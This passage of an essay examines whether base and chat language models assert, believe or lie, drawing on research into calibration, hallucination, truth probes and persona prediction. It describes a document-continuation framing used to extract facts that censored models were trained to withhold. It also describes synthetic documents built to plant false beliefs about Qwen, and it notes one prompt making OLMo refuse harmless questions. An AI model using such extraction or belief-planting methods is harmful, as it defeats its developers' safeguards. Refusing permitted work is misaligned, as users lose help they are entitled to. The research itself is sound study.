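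A single sample is a less reliable guide than the most common answer across many samples. For example, the most common answer might make up 70% of samples on each of 100 questions and be right on 70 of them. On those 70 questions, a single sample would be right 70% of the time, giving 49 right answers on average. On the other 30, the right answer makes up at most 30% of samples, which adds at most nine. A single sample would therefore be right on 49 to 58 questions on average, compared with 70 for the most common answer.

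A single draw also doesn't show how common its answer is. A sentence that names Sydney may be one of the other 30 answers, but it reads just like one that names Canberra. The informative quantity is the 70, which appears in none of the 100 answers. The user has to count the answers to get it, as a forester counts rings to get a tree's age.

This reading is useful only in a suitable context. Nakkiran and colleagues put five example questions with answers into every prompt so that the model would continue in the same style. The examples also made the text look like a quiz with an answer key. If the same question came at the end of a failed exam, the shares would presumably reflect what failing pupils write, and "Sydney" might have the largest share. The experiments show that base models are calibrated in contexts that call for right answers, which are the contexts a person looking something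 up would want to use.

### What instruction tuning changes

Post-training often makes a model's answers better but its probabilities less informative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It tests them on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and measures confidence by the probability a model gives each option's letter. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.06 is a gap of 6 percentage points.

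| Version | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the damage to calibration comes from the training and only a little from the chat format, and the amount varies greatly between models. The calibration error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.057 to 0.109. The smallest Gemma model's error rose from 0.062 to 0.421, even though its accuracy improved from 49% to 58%. The tuned version of either model is better for getting a single answer, but the base version may be better for judging how far to trust each answer.

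Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models write their confidence as a percentage. The base models did this badly, with an average calibration error of about 0.39 on the same test. A base model that gives an option a well-calibrated probability of 60% may therefore continue the text with "I am 95% sure". We would expect this if the written percentage is a prediction of what a person would write at that point. A reader who wants a well-calibrated estimate therefore has to take it from the probabilities instead of asking the model for it.

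The tuned models were also biased toward answers in the assistant's turn. They assigned these answers higher confidence than the same answers in the user's turn, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the elicitation method.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, was better calibrated than a version of the same model that also had preference training. This fits their explanation of calibration, which depends on that loss. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone made several models markedly overconfident on MMLU. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. They reduced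 the overconfidence with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for every token other than the correct one.

The two results aren't directly comparable, since one concerns groups of sampled answers and the other the letters of a multiple-choice test. The difference between the fine-tuning text and the test questions may also matter. Fine-tuning with the same loss as pretraining encourages calibration on the training text but doesn't guarantee it on other text.

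### Birthdays that appear only once

A calibrated base model would still make some mistakes even if every document in its training data were accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by comparing the task of producing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. If a model gives true statements more probability than false ones, somebody could use those probabilities to sort true from false. So where the data provides no way to sort them, the model can't reliably produce the true ones either. For a well-trained base model, the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

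Birthdays are a good example because, unlike spelling, they follow no pattern. A model can spell a word correctly in a sentence that nobody has written before, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Suppose a model has learned how people write about birthdays but has never seen Maria's. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, it can't distinguish her true birthday from the 364 false ones, and a date it generates will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

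To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. If many things in a sample appear exactly once, the sample has probably missed many more. A birdwatcher who has seen most species only once, for example, should expect to see new ones. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents. The risk is greatest for people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

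A model could avoid all these mistakes by always answering "I don't know". But documents that begin to give a person's date of birth usually go on to give one, so such a model would predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which never errs on questions of this kind can't be calibrated, even in a fairly weak sense, which requires only that statements above a certain probability make up about the same proportion of the model's output as of its training text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, and so towards some errors. They point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates, for example by having it look up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise decline to answer, but such a system would be a poor model of text.

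Repeated sampling should expose most errors of this kind, as it should with other made-up answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. If a base model spread its probability evenly over the year, even the most common date would make up only a few percent of a sample of 100.

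Other errors would be harder to catch by sampling. Some occur because the model is unsuited to the task, as when a model that works with tokens miscounts the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues also mention falsehoods that the model has learned from its training text. The model may repeat these falsehoods in nearly every sample.

### What people write about goldfish

Goldfish can remember things for months, but many people believe they forget within seconds. Suppose that 80% of texts that raise the question of how long a goldfish remembers go on to say "a few seconds" and 20% say "months". A base model that predicts these texts perfectly will produce "a few seconds" in about 80 of 100 samples. That rate accurately reflects what people write, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as the probability that the answer is true.

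The argument about easy improvements in the loss supports only calibration to texts, because lowering the share of "a few seconds" would raise the model's loss even though the answer is false. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, calibration to texts and calibration to the world largely coincided, because written answers to trivia questions and sums are mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its answers aren't typical of the training text.

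A model can be well calibrated over a whole set of questions but badly calibrated on some of them. Suppose that on 100 questions, a model's top answer always has a share of 80%. Five of the questions concern popular misconceptions, and the model gets all of them wrong. If it gets 80 of the other 95 right, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. A reader who asks about goldfish would still be wrong to put the chance of a true answer at 80%. Readers who know that a question concerns a popular misconception have reason to trust the model less than its average would suggest.

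On Mallory's view of instruments, one device can measure different things for different users. A historian might read an old novel to learn about the prejudices of its time, while another reader enjoys the story. Similarly, a folklorist could use the 80 out of 100 to study what people believe about goldfish. This would be a more direct use of the model than learning about the fish themselves, which requires the further, false assumption that people who write about goldfish are usually right.

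A reader can sometimes get more accurate output by changing the context. Prompting the model with the opening of a review article on memory in fish should make "months" more likely, if specialists write mostly accurate things and the training data contains enough of their work. The reader has to know which kinds of writer are reliable about the subject, though, and the model's probabilities don't provide that knowledge.

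### Facts that a chatbot withholds

Some models have information that they seldom give when answering as assistants. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misreport politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models occasionally gave true answers to questions they usually avoided or answered falsely, which suggested that they had the information. Another language model generated 960 questions on 12 subjects. The researchers kept 100 of those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the final test. They then tried various methods to elicit more of the information.

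One of the best methods was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document. The document described a conversation in which a user asked a censored Chinese AI a question and got an evasive reply. An analysis followed, explaining that a more objective AI would have answered differently, and the text ended where the answer of an "Unbiased AI" should begin. The two Qwen3 models in the main experiment then mentioned notably more true facts than in an ordinary chat. The method also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. In ordinary chats, these models had scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness.

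None of the methods gave the models any information about the sensitive subjects, so the facts must have come from what the models had already learned. Further training on honest answers about unrelated matters produced the largest gain. Measured over ten pooled responses to each question, it raised the share of facts the smaller Qwen3 model revealed from 26% to 73%. Pooling resembles the method of counting answers, because a fact counted as revealed only if the responses stated it more often than they contradicted it.

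These were all chat models running as text predictors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about base models. It also doesn't show that plain continuation is enough, because besides dropping the chat format, the document also called for an unbiased speaker. The continuations were also longer than other responses, which left room for more facts. Predicting somebody other than the assistant was certainly not enough, since a model that continued the *user's* side of the conversation in the chat format usually did worse than in an ordinary chat.

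The "Unbiased AI" is a simulated author, and its name doesn't guarantee that what follows is true. Continuations often contained falsehoods too, mostly as examples of what a censored model would say. Casademunt and colleagues could tell which statements were true because they had a separate list of more than 1,500 facts, which they had taken from an uncensored model's answers and checked with another model. A reader without such a list would have two conflicting accounts from the same model, one in its ordinary replies and one in the continued document, and would need a reason from outside both texts to trust either.

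## What would have to change for a model to begin asserting?

In the experiment on censored models, a short document about an "Unbiased AI" changed what the models wrote without changing the models themselves. A better prompt is the smallest change that might turn a model's output into assertion. Larger changes would be training the model for correctness or giving it something to lose by being wrong.

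### Asking for a truthful speaker

Suppose a user types "Experts have checked this article" above the opening of an encyclopedia article. In the earlier example, the author was 70% likely to be a careful encyclopedist and 30% likely to be a hoaxer, and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of about 0.75. If half of careful articles and a quarter of hoaxes carry such a line, the probability that the author is careful rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.075), or 82%, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.85. The line has this effect only because it is evidence about who is writing. If hoaxers used it more often than careful authors do, it would make "Canberra" less likely, whatever the user wanted.

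The user's line gives the model a better basis for predicting the document, and if the user deletes it, the probability goes back to 0.75. It doesn't give the model a reason to tell the truth, the way a judge's order gives a witness one. A prompt can therefore make the output much more accurate without supplying what, according to the case against assertion, is missing. It doesn't change the weights or whatever function pretraining gave the output.

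### A few words from another model

A more intrusive method changes the context while the model is writing. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) pairs a large base model with a much smaller instruction-tuned one.

1. The base model writes, always choosing its most likely token.
2. When the probability of that token falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests), the small model supplies the next word.
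3. The base model carries on from there until its confidence drops again.
4. The small model decides when the answer is finished.

A base model is usually unsure at the positions where a tuned version would write something else, and the method relies on this. In one comparison, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these positions, though only 11% of all positions fell below it. The table gives average scores on 11 sets of questions.

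| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | The two combined | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. With Gemma-2, about 5% was enough to recover more than nine-tenths of the large tuned model's performance. The small model mostly inserted words like "Great", "Here" or "1.", and the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. In one problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than her, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The Llama-2 base model wrote that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then started the question again. When the small model's words led it through the steps, it reached the right answer, 6.

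The number of words that change is a poor measure of a change in force. Putting "suppose" in front of "the capital of Australia is Canberra" adds one word and turns a claim into a supposition. So even if an assistant asserts things and its output differs from a base model's in only a few words, the base model may not be close to asserting anything.

Nudging also doesn't change the base model's weights. A text that begins "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" probably continues with a careful solution, and the base model predicts that continuation. Nudging is in effect a prompt supplied one word at a time, and it gives the base model no more of a stake in the truth than the line about experts did. This argument doesn't apply to the pair of models, because one of them has been fine-tuned.

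The result may also be a little dated. Fei and colleagues note that post-training now often aims to improve mathematics and coding, and they leave open how much of that training a few inserted words could replace. Ordinary prompting was even less dependable than nudging. A fixed prompt with three worked examples did slightly better than nudging on open-ended requests to Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but much worse on the 11 benchmarks. It also made OLMo refuse harmless questions, including every one in a set about flipping coins.

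### A function from use

A flat stone becomes a doorstop when somebody starts using it to hold a door open. Perhaps a base model's output could also acquire the function of being true through use. One user's purpose on one occasion is a weak basis for that function, but a settled practice would be a better one.

A library might run a base model on the openings of encyclopedia articles and keep it because readers find that its statements are usually right. If the statements stopped being right, the librarians would switch the model off, so the truth of its output helps explain why it is still running. Williams and Bayne similarly argue that people use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the answers are informative often enough. On the selected-effects theory, a history like this can establish a function, with the librarians doing the selecting instead of the training algorithm.

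This way of gaining a descriptive function seems as sound as the selected-effects theory, and it doesn't require changing the weights. But the function belongs to the library's arrangement of model and prompts, so the same model can have a different function elsewhere, such as when a screenwriter keeps it because it writes good dialogue for con men.

A descriptive function isn't enough for assertion either. Miners used to take canaries underground because a bird's collapse warned them of poisonous gas. The miners' practice gave the collapse the function of indicating gas, but the canaries weren't asserting that there was gas. The library would turn its model into the same general kind of instrument by relying on it.

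### Base models that have practised answering

Another possible change comes before post-training, and many developers have already made it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions or chat format. Another model classified each response as either an attempt to answer the question or a mere continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template formatted the question as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

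Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the models on questions joined to their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists everything in the 100-billion-token midtraining stage of the Allen Institute for AI's open base model of the same name. Instructions with responses make up about 6% of the data, written reasoning about 8%, and other synthetic questions and answers about 14%. The developers included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They separated the messages with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use, so an exchange looks like any other document.

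Chat data affected Olmo 3 even earlier. The developers selected web pages for the main pretraining stage using a classifier trained on examples of high-quality text, including two collections of chatbot conversations. So they chose even the ordinary web text partly for its resemblance to a chatbot's replies.

Training on instructions before post-training seems to be a general trend. *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training* (Kodama and Oda, 2026) describes it as an effective stage between plain pretraining and post-training. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), Singh, Arcee AI's head of pretraining, argues that the kind of examples used in fine-tuning are moving into pretraining itself.

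Developers can still pretrain a model without synthetic data, as Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) shows. The company pretrained its base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens, none of which it had generated with language models, and tried to remove AI-written text from what it collected. The model had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began. Microsoft AI credits the earlier training with "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but not with specifying how the model should behave. However, people also write many questions and answers, so any large corpus will contain some.

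All this makes "base model" a less useful category than it was, because it names a stage in a developer's process, while the argument against assertion concerns what training rewards. Most instruction data doesn't change what training rewards, since a wrong answer in the data still teaches the model the wrong answer. Qwen2.5 always answers, which shows that it has learned a format.

For part of the Olmo 3 midtraining data, the developers generated puzzles whose answers a program can check, had other models write solutions, and kept only the solutions that passed. These solutions are in the corpus because they are correct, so their truth helps to explain the model's weights. But they made up only 0.16% of the midtraining data, and if they gave the model's output a descriptive function at all, it was probably for similar puzzles. Given a failed geography exam to continue, the same model would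 presumably still write "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

### Training for correctness

Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model may acquire descriptive functions when developers fine-tune it for "correctness" or "groundedness". (A response is grounded, roughly, if reliable sources support it.) Developers can keep the next-token loss and choose training text whose answers somebody has checked, as with the Olmo 3 puzzles but on a larger scale. Or they can have the model write its own answers and reward the true ones.

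Rewarding true answers reverses the effect of pretraining on the failed exam. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6 on that exam. The exam continues with "Sydney", so pretraining pushes the logit for "Canberra" down with a strength of 0.4. Now suppose the model samples its own answer and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the logit for "Canberra" is up, with a strength of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It would also be up in the encyclopedia or the novel, because the reward depends on which city is the capital of Australia, not on the document.

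Reinforcement learning also gives the model's sentences a history they lack after pretraining. When training rewards the model's own true answers, it strengthens whatever in the weights produced them, so earlier true answers help to explain later ones.

Much depends on who does the scoring, though. If human raters believe that a goldfish forgets within seconds, they will reward the model for writing that it does. The output's function might then be to convince raters, and the output would be true only when raters know enough not to reward a falsehood. On subjects that raters understand well, the outputs that convince them are nearly always the true ones, and under the selected-effects theory either being true or convincing raters could probably count as the function. On other subjects, an output can convince raters without being true. Scoring with a program that checks sums avoids this problem,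 but no program can check most of what people want to know.

Fine-tuning for correctness can supply the descriptive function that pretraining doesn't, even if it often damages calibration. But it may not be enough to make the model a speaker.

### Is a trained model still predicting a character?

Perhaps post-training only teaches a model to predict one honest character very reliably, like an actor who always plays the competent geography teacher. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this on Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model from Alibaba. The "predictor" hypothesis is that the model works out what the Qwen3 character would say, including the character's mistakes. The "just-persona" hypothesis is that there is no predictor separate from the character, so the model uses everything it knows to pursue what Qwen3 cares about.

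To tell these apart, the researchers trained the model on statements of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". In one case, X was that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid, which it actually needs. They generated about 20,000 documents describing Qwen's supposed mistake, averaging about 1,000 tokens each, and mixed them with twice as many ordinary web pages. The training included no demonstrations of Qwen making the mistake.

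They then asked the model 16 questions, eight about Qwen's mistake and eight about the biochemistry, and another model graded the answers. They repeated the questions under different system prompts, which are instructions at the start of a chat. In two of the prompts they told the model that it was Qwen, in one they told it that it was Claude, and in one they asked it to role-play Qwen. They also asked the questions without a system prompt.

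From Qwen's point of view, these documents amount to "The enzyme needs lipoic acid, but I believe that it doesn't". This is a version of Moore's paradox, though not the one Zheng and colleagues tested. A sincere speaker who came to accept this about themselves would drop the false belief and stop repeating it. A predictor wouldn't have to stop, because it can predict that someone with a false belief will state it.

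| How the model met the documents | Kind of mistake | Did it repeat the mistake as fact? |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Harmless | Moderately often as Qwen, most often when role-playing Qwen, and less often otherwise |
| In training | Harmful to users | Much less often |
| In the prompt only | Harmless | No |

In all three cases, the model accepted that Qwen makes the mistake. One of the harmful mistakes was the claim that nickel carbonyl, a very toxic compound, forms only in hot industrial conditions. In fact, it can form at room temperature. Mistakes about ether, hydrofluoric acid and eating laundry pods gave similar results. The pattern had exceptions. The model seldom repeated an apparently harmless mistake about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when told that it was Claude.

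In a related test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen's knowledge stops in October 2024. If the model were predicting what Qwen would say, it should decline to answer questions about 2025 when speaking as Qwen. It declined 5% or 6% of the time when told that it was Qwen, 17% when role-playing Qwen, and 2% when told that it was Claude. Before learning the facts, it had declined between 36% and 56% of the time, so the model's own knowledge affected its answers much more than Qwen's supposed cutoff did.

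The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves like a predictor to some extent but is "mostly well described as just being Qwen-3". They call this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also warn that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part, in which case even the moderate effect would show that it was obeying system prompts rather than predicting a character. The harmful mistakes may also have been less believable than the harmless ones, although the researchers doubt that this explains the difference. One commenter suggested that the model might be a predictor with a filter on top, added by training, that blocks false or dangerous statements.

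Even on the researchers' interpretation, Qwen3-32B falls somewhat short of being a sincere speaker. A sincere speaker who knows that the enzyme needs lipoic acid won't say that it doesn't, even if saying so would be harmless. The model sometimes did, depending partly on whether the falsehood could hurt anyone. Still, pretraining gives a model no reason to treat dangerous falsehoods differently from harmless ones, so post-training probably produced the difference. The researchers would have to run the same test on a base model to show this.

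### A thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn think that assertion requires more than a descriptive function, however a model gets that function. The speaker must also be *sanctionable*, which means that its audience can penalise it for false claims in a way that is bad for it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* has a similar but less formal requirement, that anyone who publicly asserts something "stake some reputation on that assertion".

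According to Williams and Bayne, the requirement has three parts: the audience must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. All three hold when a friend has twice sent a traveller to the wrong platform, and the traveller now trusts him less. The friend notices and takes more care, and he minds not being trusted.

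Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last part with a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because nothing is bad for a thermometer. They don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

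| | Audience tracks its credibility | Sensitive to this | Losing credibility is bad for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with a button | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base model | Only for one kind of document at a time | No | Probably not |
| Chatbot tuned on human ratings | Yes | Perhaps, through training | Probably not |
| Adult speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for chatbots follow Butlin and Viebahn, who point out that human judgements of credibility shape a chatbot's dispositions during fine-tuning. A base model does worse than the thermometer. Its training ends before any reader sees a sample, and deleting a false sample doesn't change its weights. Readers can record how often its encyclopedia articles are right, but that record shouldn't affect their trust in the failed exams it generates. If the developer retrained the model on readers' complaints, that would itself be fine-tuning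 for correctness.

### Interests and blame

The thermometer is weak evidence that assertion requires interests, because it lacks much else besides interests. Williams and Bayne note that it can't understand, explain or defend its readings. They think we would be less sure that it asserts nothing if it could do these things.

Suppose instead that an engineer somehow makes every press of the button hurt the thermometer but otherwise leaves it as it is. The thermometer now has an interest in being accurate, but "20 degrees" on its display is no more a claim than it was before. So a lack of interests can't be the only thing that stops the thermometer from asserting.

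A better test would be a speaker with ordinary abilities but nothing at stake in being believed. A dying man who tells a stranger where he buried some money comes close. The stranger's opinion of him can no longer help or harm him, but he has plainly made a claim, and if he knows it is false, he has lied. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they require only the *capacity* to be sanctioned, which the man has had all his life.

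To avoid that reply, we need a speaker that has never had any interests. Suppose a machine understands questions, remembers what it has told people, gives its reasons when challenged, and publicly corrects its mistakes, but nothing is good or bad for it. Its users could ask how it knows something and hold it to the answer, but they couldn't punish it, and there would be little point in resenting its errors. This suggests that a speaker needs interests to be blamed, but not to assert.

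Someone who thinks of assertion as a commitment might object that a commitment isn't real if the speaker loses nothing by breaking it. The fear of losing credibility probably does much to keep people careful about what they say. But hearers need speakers to be careful and to correct their errors, and the imaginary machine does both without that fear. This makes the interests requirement doubtful, though the case against it depends on an intuition about a machine nobody has built.

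The dispute over whether assertion requires interests matters more for chatbots than for base models. If it doesn't, a chatbot tuned for correctness might assert things, provided it met the other conditions. A base model would still have nothing in it that responds to its readers' corrections.

### Half-way to asserting

Williams and Bayne think there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether chatbots assert, and they draw an analogy with children learning to talk. A toddler who is asked about her day says "Zoo!", and an adult who knows the family's plans works out what she means. She seems to be doing much the same thing as an older brother who says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her own words, as when a child with a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is says "dino!" at a picture. She has a limited grasp of what other people think, and losing credibility isn't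 bad for her in any robust sense. She can learn from an adult who tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros.

On their view, the toddler makes *proto-assertions*, which have only some of the features of assertion or have them in a limited form. They compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps but can't yet walk properly. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have objected that nobody can partly perform a speech act, just as nobody can half-promise something. This may be true of the acts but not of the abilities behind them, since a child can be partly able to ride a bicycle even if she either stays on or falls off at each attempt.

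Williams and Bayne conclude that current chatbots are proto-asserters. They think chatbots partly understand many words, as a blind person can partly understand "red". They also cite an experiment in which researchers made two Llama models treat false statements as true by shifting their internal activations, which suggests the models have states somewhat like beliefs. They regard chatbots' reasoning about other minds as brittle at best, but think chatbots probably have an implicit grasp of the norms of assertion, because their behaviour mostly conforms to them. In the tests on Moore's paradox, however, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so some of this grasp may be knowledge of philosophy.

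If we simply count features of assertion, a base model does surprisingly well. Much of a chatbot's understanding comes from pretraining, and its belief-like states probably do too. In the right document, a base model will write defences, explanations and retractions, and it moves easily between reports, questions and stories. Williams and Bayne use features like these to explain why the thermometer with a button is not a proto-asserter, but they don't say how many are enough or whether they must be connected.

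The features of assertion in a toddler's speech are connected. She says "Zoo!" because she remembers the zoo and wants to tell someone about it, and when an adult corrects her, she is the one who learns. In a base model's output, these features may belong to different characters, such as a pupil who is ignorant, a teacher who corrects and a con man who stubbornly defends a claim. So a base model trained only on ordinary documents doesn't seem to be a proto-asserter, even though its text can have many of these features and resemble adult assertion more closely than a toddler's speech does.

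Models like Olmo 3's base version are harder to classify. Their training included question answering and, for some puzzles, solutions that developers kept because they were correct. If any base model makes proto-assertions, it is probably one of these answering such a puzzle. But when a user tells the model that an answer is wrong, this only adds a line to the document, and the model may well give the same wrong answer to the next user who asks.

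## Can a base model be dishonest?

A lie is usually defined as an assertion of what the speaker believes to be false, so a base model that asserts nothing does not lie, even if it writes a wrong answer when the right one seems to be available to it. For example, it might name Canberra as Australia's capital when continuing an encyclopedia article, but Sydney when continuing a failed exam. We might suspect a person who did this of lying.

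Some definitions of lying require a particular intention instead of an assertion. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher James Mahon, who defines lying as making a statement you believe to be false and intending the receiver to accept it as true. The suspect who repeats an alibi he knows is false, with no hope of convincing the police, lies under the assertion-based definition but not under Mahon's. If pretraining gives a base model no intentions about its readers, as seems likely, the model does not lie under either definition.

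### Deceiving without lying

Immanuel Kant described someone who packs his luggage so that onlookers will think he is leaving on a journey. He deceives them without lying, because he says nothing. People can also deceive by concealing things. The con man would do this if he tore the page about Canberra out of the tourist's guidebook. He could even deceive the tourist by telling the truth. If the tourist asks about the capital, he could reply that Parliament House is a short walk away, which may be true because the state of New South Wales has its own parliament in Sydney.

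Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have proposed a definition of deception for AI systems that covers these cases, and Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. Under this definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first doesn't believe. The definition doesn't require assertion or language.

A sample that names Sydney could easily give a reader a false belief. Whether the model would have deceived that reader depends on what the model believes and intends.

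### One set of probabilities, three answers

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a *credence*. A base model outputs probabilities, but these may not be its credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences in these models: asking the model how confident it is, counting its answers over many trials, and reading off the probability of a word such as "Yes".

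Asking a model for its credence is unreliable because the program draws the reply at random from several possible replies. Sampling many answers and counting how often each appears avoids this problem, but the counts depend on the temperature and on whether the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1, the usual setting in training, and keeping every token. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the counts reveal credences. Calibration doesn't supply one, because a model's answers can match the frequencies in its training text whether or not it has any confidence in them.

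There are several ways to read off a probability, so the method is less direct than it sounds. Suppose the prompt is "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Depending on the method, these invented figures give three different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Count "Yes" only | 0.55 | 55% |
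| Count every word that means yes | 0.55 + 0.05 | 60% |
| Divide that by the total for words that mean yes or no | 0.60 / 0.80 | 75% |

None of the rules works for the answer "Probably". It expresses an attitude to the claim, so ignoring it seems wrong, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 55% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all these probabilities.

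A base model's output depends much more on the choice of document than on the choice of rule. If its output probabilities were credences about Australia, the model would be almost certain that the capital is Canberra when given the encyclopedia, then favour Sydney when given the exam paper. Keeling and Street remark that if researchers attributed to a model only confidence about which token follows a given text, those attributions could be mere shorthand for its probabilities. This seems the right way to understand a base model's output. A probability of 0.6 for "Sydney" on the exam is an estimate of what the pupil wrote, and we can't infer from it which city the model takes to be the capital.

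### Looking for belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for beliefs in a model's internal states instead. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict tokens can't have any. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still track the truth about many things because it helps. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

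- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: it takes the same form for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to output.

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small separate program that receives a model's internal activations but not the text. The simplest kind subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

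Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Each prompt contained two true and two false statements, labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by a new statement for the model to label. They found the direction using five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They also added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, to see whether the model's own labels would change. An effect of 1 in the table would mean the labels shifted as far as they could.

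| Subject of the statements | Probe's accuracy | Effect on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81% | 0.83 |
| Spanish words in English | 97% | 0.78 |
| Inventors | 93% | 0.73 |
| Kinds of animal | 97% | 0.72 |
| Chemical symbols | 92% | 0.79 |
| General facts | 77% | 0.61 |

The direction comes from pretraining. Du and colleagues found nearly the same direction in the post-trained versions, whereas the direction for refusing harmful requests changed a great deal. A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the post-trained models as probes trained on those models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) shows that the probe doesn't create the pattern itself. Four kinds of probe perfectly separated true statements about animals from false ones using the pretrained weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but did little or no better than chance when the same network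 had random weights.

These results are strong on accuracy and fairly strong on uniformity, since the probe worked on subjects it hadn't trained on. Coherence has been harder to achieve. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that scored over 80% on sentences like "Penguins can fly". When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so those probes had probably found something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that uniformity is also a problem across prompts. The direction found with no instruction was quite different from the one found when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, and probes didn't transfer consistently between the two. Probes for arithmetic held up better than probes for facts. If asking the model to judge a statement can change the direction, changing the type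 of document, such as from an encyclopedia to an exam, might change it too.

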